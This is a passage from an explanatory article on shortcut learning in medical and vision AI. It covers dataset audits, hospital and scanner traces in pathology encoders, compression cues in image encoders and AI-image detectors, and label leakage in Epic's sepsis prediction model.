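Year, height and width scored highest on both measures. Age was about two thirds as informative as the year, but the networks could hardly detect it from the skin. Skin colour was easier to detect but gave no information about malignancy in this data set, so a model would have gained nothing by using it as a shortcut. The model could still do badly on skin colours that are rare in the training data.

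Image size has no medical connection with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. ICT&health describes a data set from two clinics with different cameras, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer. A model could learn to treat camera quality as a sign of the disease. Rulers were a second cue, because one clinic regularly included them in its pictures to track the growth of lesions. In The Jerusalem Post, Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher on G-AUDIT, warned about using such a model on smartphone pictures, which have no ruler and come from an unfamiliar camera.

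Drenkow and colleagues say only that information about a picture's original size survives resizing and cropping "either directly or via proxy". Resizing may leave a direct trace. Shrinking a picture from 896 pixels across to 224 averages about 16 original pixels into each new one, while shrinking from 448 averages only four. Averaging reduces random noise, so if both pictures began with the same amount of noise, the one that was originally larger would end up with about half as much as the other.

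The network may instead be recognising the camera. A camera that takes pictures of a particular size also has its own lens, lighting and colours, and traces of these can survive resizing. The audit doesn't separate the two explanations. The difference matters to developers because saving every picture at the same size would not remove those traces.

### How much accuracy is at stake

A developer can't tell from a utility of 0.05 how badly a model might fail. G-AUDIT therefore has an optional calibration step, which uses an artificial attribute that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The researchers put the watermark on every malignant picture and no benign one. They then weaken this link to varying degrees by choosing pictures at random and removing the watermark if it is present or adding it if it is absent, and train a diagnostic model at each strength.

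Each model is tested twice. In the first test, the watermark correlates with the diagnosis as it did in training. In the second, every benign picture has the watermark and no malignant one does. The difference in AUC between the tests is the loss for that level of utility, meaning how well the watermark predicted the diagnosis in training. When the watermark was as predictive as year, height and width are in ISIC 2019, the loss was about 0.2.

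That figure is an approximate upper limit. A real camera trace is harder to detect than a watermark, and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the old correlation completely. If the correlation simply disappeared, the model would no longer benefit from the cue, but the cue wouldn't systematically mislead it. The calibration tests only one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show the combined effect of several cues.

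Some evidence suggests that the two scores predict real damage. Pavlak and colleagues added artifacts to skin pictures in 36 combinations of artifact and correlation strength. Their method detected 32. The four it missed all involved very light JPEG compression and had practically no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artifacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation between 0.72 and 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. However, the researchers inserted these artifacts themselves, and natural ones may be messier.

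### Missing temperatures and hospital departments

G-AUDIT also works on tables and text. Drenkow and colleagues used it on the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict death from 40 features covering the first 24 hours. One cue it identified was a missing temperature reading. The data set filled the gap with a negative number, which any model can distinguish from a real temperature.

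Missing values made up a large share of the most detectable potential shortcuts in these records. Treatments such as dopamine and ventilation were also highly detectable, but using them to predict death may be justified.

The calibration again gave worst-case losses of up to 0.2 AUC for some attributes in the table, assuming that a model could detect them perfectly. Detectability scores also varied between simple and complex models, and the stronger models did not always score higher, so the researchers suggest using several.

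The text data came from doctors' notes at Johns Hopkins, and models had to decide whether a phrase stigmatised the patient, as when a doctor writes that someone "claims" to brush their teeth. In two of the three tasks, the note's medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

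### Risk without proof of reliance

All the models in the G-AUDIT study were research models, and a high score on both measures does not show that any of them used the attribute. The researchers trained a malignancy classifier on the ISIC images and ran a linear probe on it. The probe recovered the year and the image height almost perfectly, but showing that the classifier relied on either would require an intervention like the one with the ink, or at least a matched test set.

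The scores also can't show whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign. Age is a real risk factor for skin cancer, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are a problem. The scores aren't easily comparable between data sets, so there is no fixed level at which an attribute becomes dangerous.

A more basic limit is that G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically find shortcuts that researchers had previously discovered by inspection, such as watermarks on X-rays, but it can do this only if the data set lists which images have a watermark.

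Pavlak and colleagues could screen HAM10000, an older collection of skin pictures from two sites, for ink because other researchers had already labelled its pictures for ink and rulers. Ink ranked fourth among the attributes they considered a concern, behind the source of the picture, skin colour and rulers. The ISIC 2019 audit had no column for ink, so it could not have flagged the cue that misled the commercial classifier.

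## Image encoders that record the hospital and the camera

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding that other models can use. Developers often freeze a trained encoder and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, because this needs far fewer labelled examples than training a whole network. The Mount Sinai hip models worked this way, using an encoder trained on everyday photographs.

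If the encoder records the hospital or the camera, every classifier built on it receives that information. As with the pneumonia models, whether a classifier relies on it depends on how strongly the hospital or camera correlates with the label in the classifier's own training data. The classifier's developers may not know which images the encoder was trained on.

### Tissue slides and the robustness index

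Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Pathology encoders learn from scans of these slices, mostly without labels. The colours in a scan depend on the laboratory's chemicals and staining procedure, and each scanner adds further differences.

To compare how strongly encoders represent the disease and the hospital, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, cut 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types. The slides came from five medical centres, and each cancer type came from at least three of them. For every patch, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is

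R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

Here i runs over all the patches and j over the 50 nearest neighbours of each one. y is the cancer type, c is the hospital, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The top line counts the neighbours with the same cancer type, and the bottom line counts those from the same hospital. If on average 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 30/40, or 0.75.

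Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow reached 0.93. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, worse than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. With Virchow2's embeddings, the accuracies were 95.7% and 78.6%. The accuracies for hospital and cancer type are not entirely comparable, because a small patch may not contain enough tissue structure to identify the cancer type, whereas stain and scanner affect every patch.

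An index of 1 is also a weak result, because an encoder that recorded neither cancer type nor hospital would score about 1. In this data set, neighbours picked at random would share the cancer type about 21% of the time and the hospital equally often.

### Errors that follow the hospital

De Jong and colleagues then checked whether the hospital contributed to wrong diagnoses. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. This let them trace every mistake to the patches that caused it. They limited the analysis to breast and colon cancer, the two types with slides from all five centres.

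If the hospital played no part, about one fifth of a misclassified patch's closest neighbours with the wrong cancer type should come from the same hospital as that patch. The share was higher for every encoder, and it exceeded 95% for Phikon-v2.

The nearest-neighbour result is better evidence of harm than a high probe score, but it applies to one very simple classifier. A trained classifier could learn to ignore the parts of the embedding that reveal the hospital. The researchers tested this with logistic regression, which learns a separate weight for each number in the embedding. It tended to fail on the same patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital. This suggests that the hospital can mislead trained classifiers too, although some of those patches may just be hard to classify.

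Developers could also try to remove information about the hospital from the embeddings afterwards. De Jong and colleagues doubt this can be done cleanly, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so information about the hospital overlaps with information about disease.

The robustness index requires the cancer type of every patch. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, proposed a measure that requires only the hospital each slide came from. They average the embeddings of each slide's patches, compress the result to two dimensions and measure how tightly the slides cluster by hospital. A score near 0 means the hospitals overlap, and a score near 1 means they form separate clusters.

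On 621 skin-tumour slides from Valencia and Granada, which used different scanners, eight encoders had hospital-clustering scores between 0.028 and 0.686. The absolute correlation between these scores and the robustness index was 0.89. Encoders with tighter hospital clusters also tended to be worse at telling six tumour types apart. The clustering score accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy with a simple similarity-based classifier and 35% with one that learned which patches to emphasise. Eight encoders is a small sample, though, and PLIP, which had the worst score, was trained on pathology pictures posted on Twitter, so it may have been weak for other reasons.

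### PathoROB and the robustness margin

A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the hospital counts on both lines of de Jong and colleagues' ratio, so it says nothing about which of the two made the embeddings similar. PathoROB, a later benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, leaves such neighbours out. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give its revised index as

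RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and OS is the number with different biology from the same hospital. The index runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 biology and hospital have equal influence. In the example above, where 30 of 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, at least 20 must share both. If exactly 20 do, then 10 share only the cancer type and 20 share only the hospital, so the index is 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33.

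According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for prostate cancer, Kömen and colleagues found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 among 20 encoders. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and statistically correcting the embeddings, even together, did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

Grisi and colleagues point out that the revised index doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are and excludes any patch that has no SO or OS neighbour nearby. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, the index excluded more than half of the patches for every encoder. The excluded patches also differed between encoders, so their scores were based on slightly different data.

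Their alternative gives every patch its own score, called a margin:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

For each patch, d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another hospital, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital. The margin is (d_OS − d_SO)/(d_OS + d_SO), which is positive when biology dominates and negative when the hospital does. If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

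That was the median margin of Virchow2, which shared first place on Camelyon. The medians of the 20 pathology encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 13 were positive. On the benchmark's other two data sets, nearly all were positive. By this measure, most of the encoders no longer represent the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that encoders did.

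However, an encoder with a good median can still be vulnerable on many patches. The hospital outweighed or equalled biology for 12.9% of patches even with Virchow2, and for 99.3% with the worst encoder, Hibou-L. Specialised training does not guarantee a good median. DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue.

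The researchers also tested whether the margin predicts how much a classifier's performance falls when the hospital and the diagnosis are linked in its training data. They trained linear classifiers on data with progressively stronger links, and those using encoders with higher margins lost less performance. On test images from the hospitals in the training data, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93, depending on the data set. It was weaker for new hospitals, at 0.64 to 0.85, where other differences between hospitals also affect performance.

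A simple probe recognised the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy across all 20 encoders, and the small differences in accuracy predicted the encoders' ranking by margin almost perfectly. A hospital probe may therefore be good enough for choosing between encoders, but the margin is more useful for finding the particular patches on which an encoder is likely to fail. Like a matched test set, the margin works only for sources that somebody has recorded.

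### Fine-tuning on the same tissue

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pretrained encoders. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the encoders mostly did better on other pathology tasks too. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, while the original Phikon improved much less, from 0.48 to 0.63. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon patches clustered partly by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards they clustered by the presence of cancer instead, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

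As of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues had not published how their fine-tuning works. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes this and describes an open method called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses a public collection in which researchers stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue with 13 procedures and scanned each slice on seven machines, producing 91 versions of every spot in the tissue.

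In each training step, the encoder receives a spot in one version and has to find the same spot among 900 patches from a second version. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so recognising these doesn't help and the encoder has to rely on the tissue itself. The method trains only small added components, which amount to less than 5% of the encoder's parameters, and leaves the original network unchanged.

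Seven encoders that had scored between 0.47 and 0.86 on PathoROB reached 0.84 to 0.91. The team also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so this result is not fully independent. But all seven encoders also improved on 38 classification tasks from a collection the team did not use for that decision. For several encoders, the classifiers' probabilities became less accurate.

*Contrastive fine-tuning* also cites an experiment in which scanning the same slides on different machines shifted such probabilities but left AUC largely unchanged, much as happened with the Adelaide fracture model's scores at Stanford. Most of these pathology encoders are publicly available, but the studies tested them on research collections, not in a product used to diagnose patients.

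### Reading the camera from a photograph

Encoders for ordinary photographs also record the source of a photograph. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 such encoders in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Some had learned from labelled pictures, some from pictures alone, and others were vision-language encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match pictures with their captions.

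The researchers used linear probes. For JPEG compression, the procedure was as follows:

1. Save each training photograph with one of six compression settings, chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the subject of the picture gives no clue to the setting.
2. Run the photographs through the frozen encoder and keep the embeddings.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the setting. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can use only information that is already easy to extract.
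4. Test it on new photographs and compare the accuracy with guessing, which is right one time in six.

With some vision-language encoders, the probe identified the compression, sharpening and resizing settings more than 80% of the time each. Sharpening and resizing each had three options.

Cameras were harder to test because nobody can assign them at random to existing photographs, and a probe might infer a long lens from the bird in the picture. The researchers therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and test data, and covered the central 95% of each picture, which left encoders unable to recognise its subject. Probes could still identify the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time for every vision-language encoder and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. The encoders therefore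 retain some information about the camera, but the signal is much weaker than the one from compression.

### Measuring the distraction

These probes show that an encoder contains the information. To test whether that information affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues changed the compression while keeping the photographs the same. They classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours twice, once when only the examples of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and once when only the examples of the wrong classes did.

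Stojnić and colleagues turned this into a single measure of distraction:

Δ = |A(correct class matches) − A(wrong classes match)|

where A is the accuracy in each situation. If an encoder is right 80% of the time when compression helps and 74% when it misleads, the distraction is 6 points. An encoder that ignored compression would score 0. Because only the compression changes, this is a counterfactual audit, and a large Δ proves reliance, at least for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

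Compression had the largest effect of the processing settings, and vision-language encoders were the most affected. But the two situations are deliberately extreme. When the researchers assigned the examples random settings, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform compression. The trace lowers accuracy most when it correlates with the class.

To test the effect of the camera, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find its partner among the others. One encoder succeeded almost every time when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query. In the failed matches, the encoder placed a different scene from the same type of camera closer to the query than the same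 scene from the other type.

### Where the traces come from

Ramos and colleagues couldn't say why encoders pick up these traces. In 2026 Stojnić and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, proposed that it happens because what a picture shows correlates, in the training data, with how it was taken or saved. Photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for building plots, for example, so lens information can help an encoder match a picture with its label or caption.

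They began with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the link between class and JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which extends the phi coefficient to variables with more than two values. V was 0.047 in the common version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one with about 21,000 classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but both links are very weak and the two collections differ in other ways.

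The team therefore created links of known strength between image class and JPEG setting. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings at random and resaved the pictures. At a strength of 80%, for example, 80% of the pictures had the setting of their class and the rest had a random one. They then trained a new network at each strength.

With no link, a probe barely beat chance at identifying the compression, and it did worse than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. As the link became stronger, both the probe's accuracy and the distraction increased. At the highest strengths, the network was also clearly worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures. But its accuracy increased on test pictures with the same planted link, as it had for the pneumonia models.

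The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera, although the researchers had planted neither cue. This suggests that a useful compression cue makes a network keep fine pixel detail in general. Consistent with this, every network picked up the traces in its early layers, but the one trained on the original ImageNet lost much of them in its deeper layers, while a network trained with a strong link retained them.

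The researchers used LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, to study camera settings. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and built three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each. The association between topic and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396 in the subset with the strongest link, 0.255 in an ordinary sample and 0.166 in the subset with the weakest link. CLIP-style encoders trained on the strongest subset were the most influenced by camera settings and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the weakest subset were the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least influenced by camera settings.

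This experiment is less well controlled than the one with planted compression, because the team could not change which camera had taken a picture and had to choose different pictures for each subset. The probes also gave less conclusive results than the distraction measure. Still, both experiments support the same conclusion, and the results of the compression experiment are hard to explain without a causal link.

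### Removing the traces

Augmentation means altering training pictures at random so that a network can't depend on details that change. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without augmentation and found that it greatly reduced the traces of processing. Stojnić and colleagues later found that a combination of colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale worked best. Augmentation probably explains part of the difference between types of encoder, since those that learn from pictures alone usually train with heavy augmentation. It can't explain all of the difference, because SigLIP, a vision-language encoder trained without heavy augmentation, recorded less about compression than similar encoders.

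Augmentation requires training the encoder again. Adversarial removal works on a finished one. Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer that transforms the embeddings and train it against a linear classifier, in two alternating steps:

1. The classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the transformed embeddings, while the added layer stays fixed.
2. The added layer learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, while the classifier stays fixed. It also learns to push apart pictures that share a JPEG setting and to stay close to the original embeddings, so that it doesn't destroy useful information.

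The researchers repeat both steps ten times. They need to know the compression settings, but they can create these themselves by resaving the pictures.

The table shows results for a network trained on the original ImageNet. The upper rows give probe accuracy, and the distraction rows are in percentage points.

| | No remedy | Augmentation | Adversarial removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for JPEG setting (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
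| Probe for resizing (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe for manufacturer (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Adversarial removal used only the JPEG settings, yet it also reduced the traces of resizing and of the camera. This result is more encouraging than the one for the knee X-ray models, which switched to a new cue when researchers blocked an old one. The difference may be that compression, resizing and camera noise all affect the same fine pixel detail, whereas a site marker and the year of an X-ray have little in common.

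Neither remedy erased the traces. Even with both, the probes still did much better than guessing, and a more complex classifier might recover more than a linear one can. The distraction from compression almost disappeared, though, while object recognition fell by less than two points. Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on sketches of objects from 26.4% to 30.0%, which fits the idea that it had relied on details sketches don't have. Encoders that were not very sensitive to begin with sometimes got worse on unusual pictures after adversarial removal.

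### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images are meant to use some low-level traces, such as the faint patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. File format and image size are still incidental, because anyone can compress or resize a real photograph or a generated one.

These properties often correlate with the label in the training data. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six data sets for such detectors and found that the real photographs were mostly JPEGs, while the generated pictures were PNGs, a lossless format. The generated pictures also came in a few fixed sizes. The researchers then trained detectors on GenImage, a large data set of ImageNet photographs and pictures from eight generators.

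The detectors classified many more generated pictures as real after the pictures were compressed, even lightly. Compression might have caused this by destroying the generator's patterns, so the researchers also tested real portraits that had never been compressed, which contain no such patterns. A detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real. Light compression raised that to 94.8% and heavy compression to 100%, so the detector was using compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

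Image size had a similar effect. After the team removed the difference in compression, detectors still made more mistakes on real photographs that were about as large as the generated pictures in their training data. For example, a detector trained on 128-pixel pictures from the generator BigGAN recognised most real photographs but had trouble with very small ones.

Training on data without either difference raised average accuracy on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 points for two kinds of network. All of these were research models, but a deployed detector with this shortcut would be more likely to classify a generated picture as real after it was uploaded to social media, because platforms often compress uploads automatically.

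Later researchers have built checks for the problem into their work. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real photographs. Its method, which relies on a model of only real images, performed well on both, while some competing detectors were less consistent. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on real and generated pictures that are all uncompressed, and on a version of GenImage in which the generated pictures have about the same JPEG quality as the real ones. It also uses generated pictures that closely match the content of real ones, so that a detector can't succeed by learning what people like to generate.

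Stojnić and colleagues argue that sensitivity to such traces can help networks detect generated pictures. In their tests, networks trained with strong planted links between compression and class did this noticeably better than a network trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But they followed the test set-up of Ojha and colleagues, whose data are among the six sets in which Grommelt and colleagues found real pictures stored as JPEGs and generated ones as PNGs. A network that has learned to recognise compression would have an advantage on such data even if it had learned nothing about generators. Repeating the test with both kinds of picture in the same format would show how much of the improvement depends on file format.

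## A sepsis alarm that followed the timing of doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, so many hospitals run software meant to warn doctors in advance. One of the most common is the Epic sepsis model. Its maker, Epic Systems, also sells electronic record software that serves 54% of US patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

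Like the skin cancer network that reacted to ink, the sepsis model was already a product when researchers tested it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether it could identify patients with sepsis before their doctors began to act.

The version they studied is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a risk:

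risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input from the patient's record, b₀ is a constant, and each other b is the weight on its input. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns. The model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

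The inputs include antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they suspect an infection. This input therefore partly records what a doctor already thinks, much as the priority of an X-ray order did at Mount Sinai. This can cause label leakage, where the inputs contain clues to the answer that don't yet exist when a prediction would be most useful.

### One patient's timeline

Suppose a patient arrives at 8 am with a fever. The times and scores in this example are imaginary.

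| Time | What happens | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 11:40 | Nurses record temperature, pulse and blood pressure | 2 to 4 |
| 12:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood | 4 |
| 12:20 | The model produces its next score | 10 |
| 12:45 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 10 |
| 15:00 | The patient's blood pressure falls | 30 |

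The score can jump at 12:20 without any change in the patient's body. If the antibiotic input has a weight of 1, then switching it from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of sepsis by e, or about 2.7. If the score is read as a percentage, it rises from 4 to about 10, which is above the alert threshold.

The doctor orders treatment 20 minutes before the alarm goes off. A conventional evaluation would still count the alarm as a successful early warning, because it goes off 25 minutes before the patient meets the criteria.

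In the Michigan data, 84.8% of the 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis had at least one order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis before the patient met the criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point, and the median blood culture order came 46 minutes before.

### Moving the cut-off

Kamran and colleagues used the scores the model had produced during 77,582 adult hospital stays between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of those stays. The researchers treated four orders as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen.

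They then chose a cut-off time, gave each stay the highest score it had reached by then, and calculated the AUC. They repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The imaginary patient would get a score of 30 with the cut-off at discharge, 10 with it at the sepsis criteria, and 4 with it at the first order.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
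| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before an order for a blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is more relevant to the role of orders than the drop from 0.87 to 0.62. The first drop is weak evidence because scores from after the onset of sepsis can also reflect the illness itself. Among the individual orders, the blood culture made the biggest difference, and Kamran and colleagues note that doctors may order one when they strongly suspect sepsis.

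At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of the stays with sepsis when the researchers counted every prediction. That fell to 38% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 20% when they counted only those made before any of the four orders. Under that last restriction, 5% of the flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about the rate a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

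The AUC of 0.87 measures how well the model ranks pairs of patients, not how many patients it identifies. The University of Michigan misdescribed it as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time, and Becker's Hospital Review repeated the error.

### Orders or missing data?

An earlier cut-off removes every later measurement along with the doctor's suspicion, and a model with less information should do worse anyway. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record by the first suspicious order, compared with 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria.

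Kamran and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse when judged on predictions made before treatment than on those made before patients met the sepsis criteria, although the gap was smaller for patients with more orders. This is only a partial control, because within each group the later cut-off still gave the model more data.

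In the second, more informative test, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders.

| | Before the sepsis criteria | Before any of the four orders | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model didn't use orders, so its drop must have other causes. If Epic's model lost about as much for the same reasons, orders could explain only about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop. This estimate is rough because missing data may not affect two models with different inputs equally. Nursing scores may also partly reflect suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues likewise attribute the drop to both reliance on treatment orders and a lack of early data.

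Length of stay may also have affected the AUC. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, by which time the model would have scored them about 15 times. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for more than 250 scores. If the researchers counted scores up to discharge for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high maximum. This could explain why the AUC was 0.47, slightly below 0.5, and would mean that this figure understates how well the model could compare two patients at the same point in their stays.

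The evidence that the model relied on doctors' orders is good but indirect. Kamran and colleagues did not run a counterfactual audit, which would mean deleting the antibiotics from a patient's record and recalculating the score. Anyone who knows the weights of a logistic regression could do this easily, but Epic's formula is proprietary.

### Epic's reply

In its reply to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic did not dispute the numbers. A spokesperson pointed to hospitals that had used the same model with different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in antibiotic use.

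An alarm that follows a doctor's first order could still be useful. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of the stays with sepsis, and an alarm that goes off after a lactate test but before antibiotics might speed up treatment. It could also alert a nurse who doesn't know what the doctor suspects. The cut-off study measured only whether the model was ahead of doctors, so it doesn't show whether the alarms changed what doctors did.

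The evidence for a benefit is weak, though. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that the 44% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison using billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alarm project made staff more alert to sepsis, they may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody received better care. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

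### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Its inputs still include medication records.

The company also changed its definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher had criticised the old definition for relying on billing codes alone. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

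Early results were encouraging. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi in one hospital's emergency department, where the new version had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. All four had retrained the model on local data.

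The new version's AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. When the researchers moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. The old version did worse at every site. Among the sepsis cases the new version caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

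False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital can't assume another's setting will work.

A subtler problem is that the label depends on doctors' decisions. Under Sepsis-3 as these researchers applied it, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised are not counted. The alarms were also live, so an alarm could have led a doctor to place the orders that made the patient a case. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because it removes late information from the inputs but leaves the doctor's decisions in the label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version replaced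 the old one.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the effect of live alarms by running the model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. Across 198,494 visits, the model's AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. Excluding predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but the researchers had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so this cut-off could have changed little.

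The result for another definition, SEP-1, is more useful because that definition dates sepsis from the patient's condition. The AUC was 0.94 and fell only slightly with the same cut-offs, which suggests that the new version identifies many patients before those orders.

Using only predictions from before the first lactate order gave a less reassuring result. The AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which doesn't fit well with the article's report of no significant degradation. Part of the drop may come from a change in the mix of patients, because a measure of precision that normally rises when sepsis is more common went up from 0.24 to 0.38. At Wong and colleagues' four health systems, the lactate cut-off lowered the AUC by no more than 0.02.

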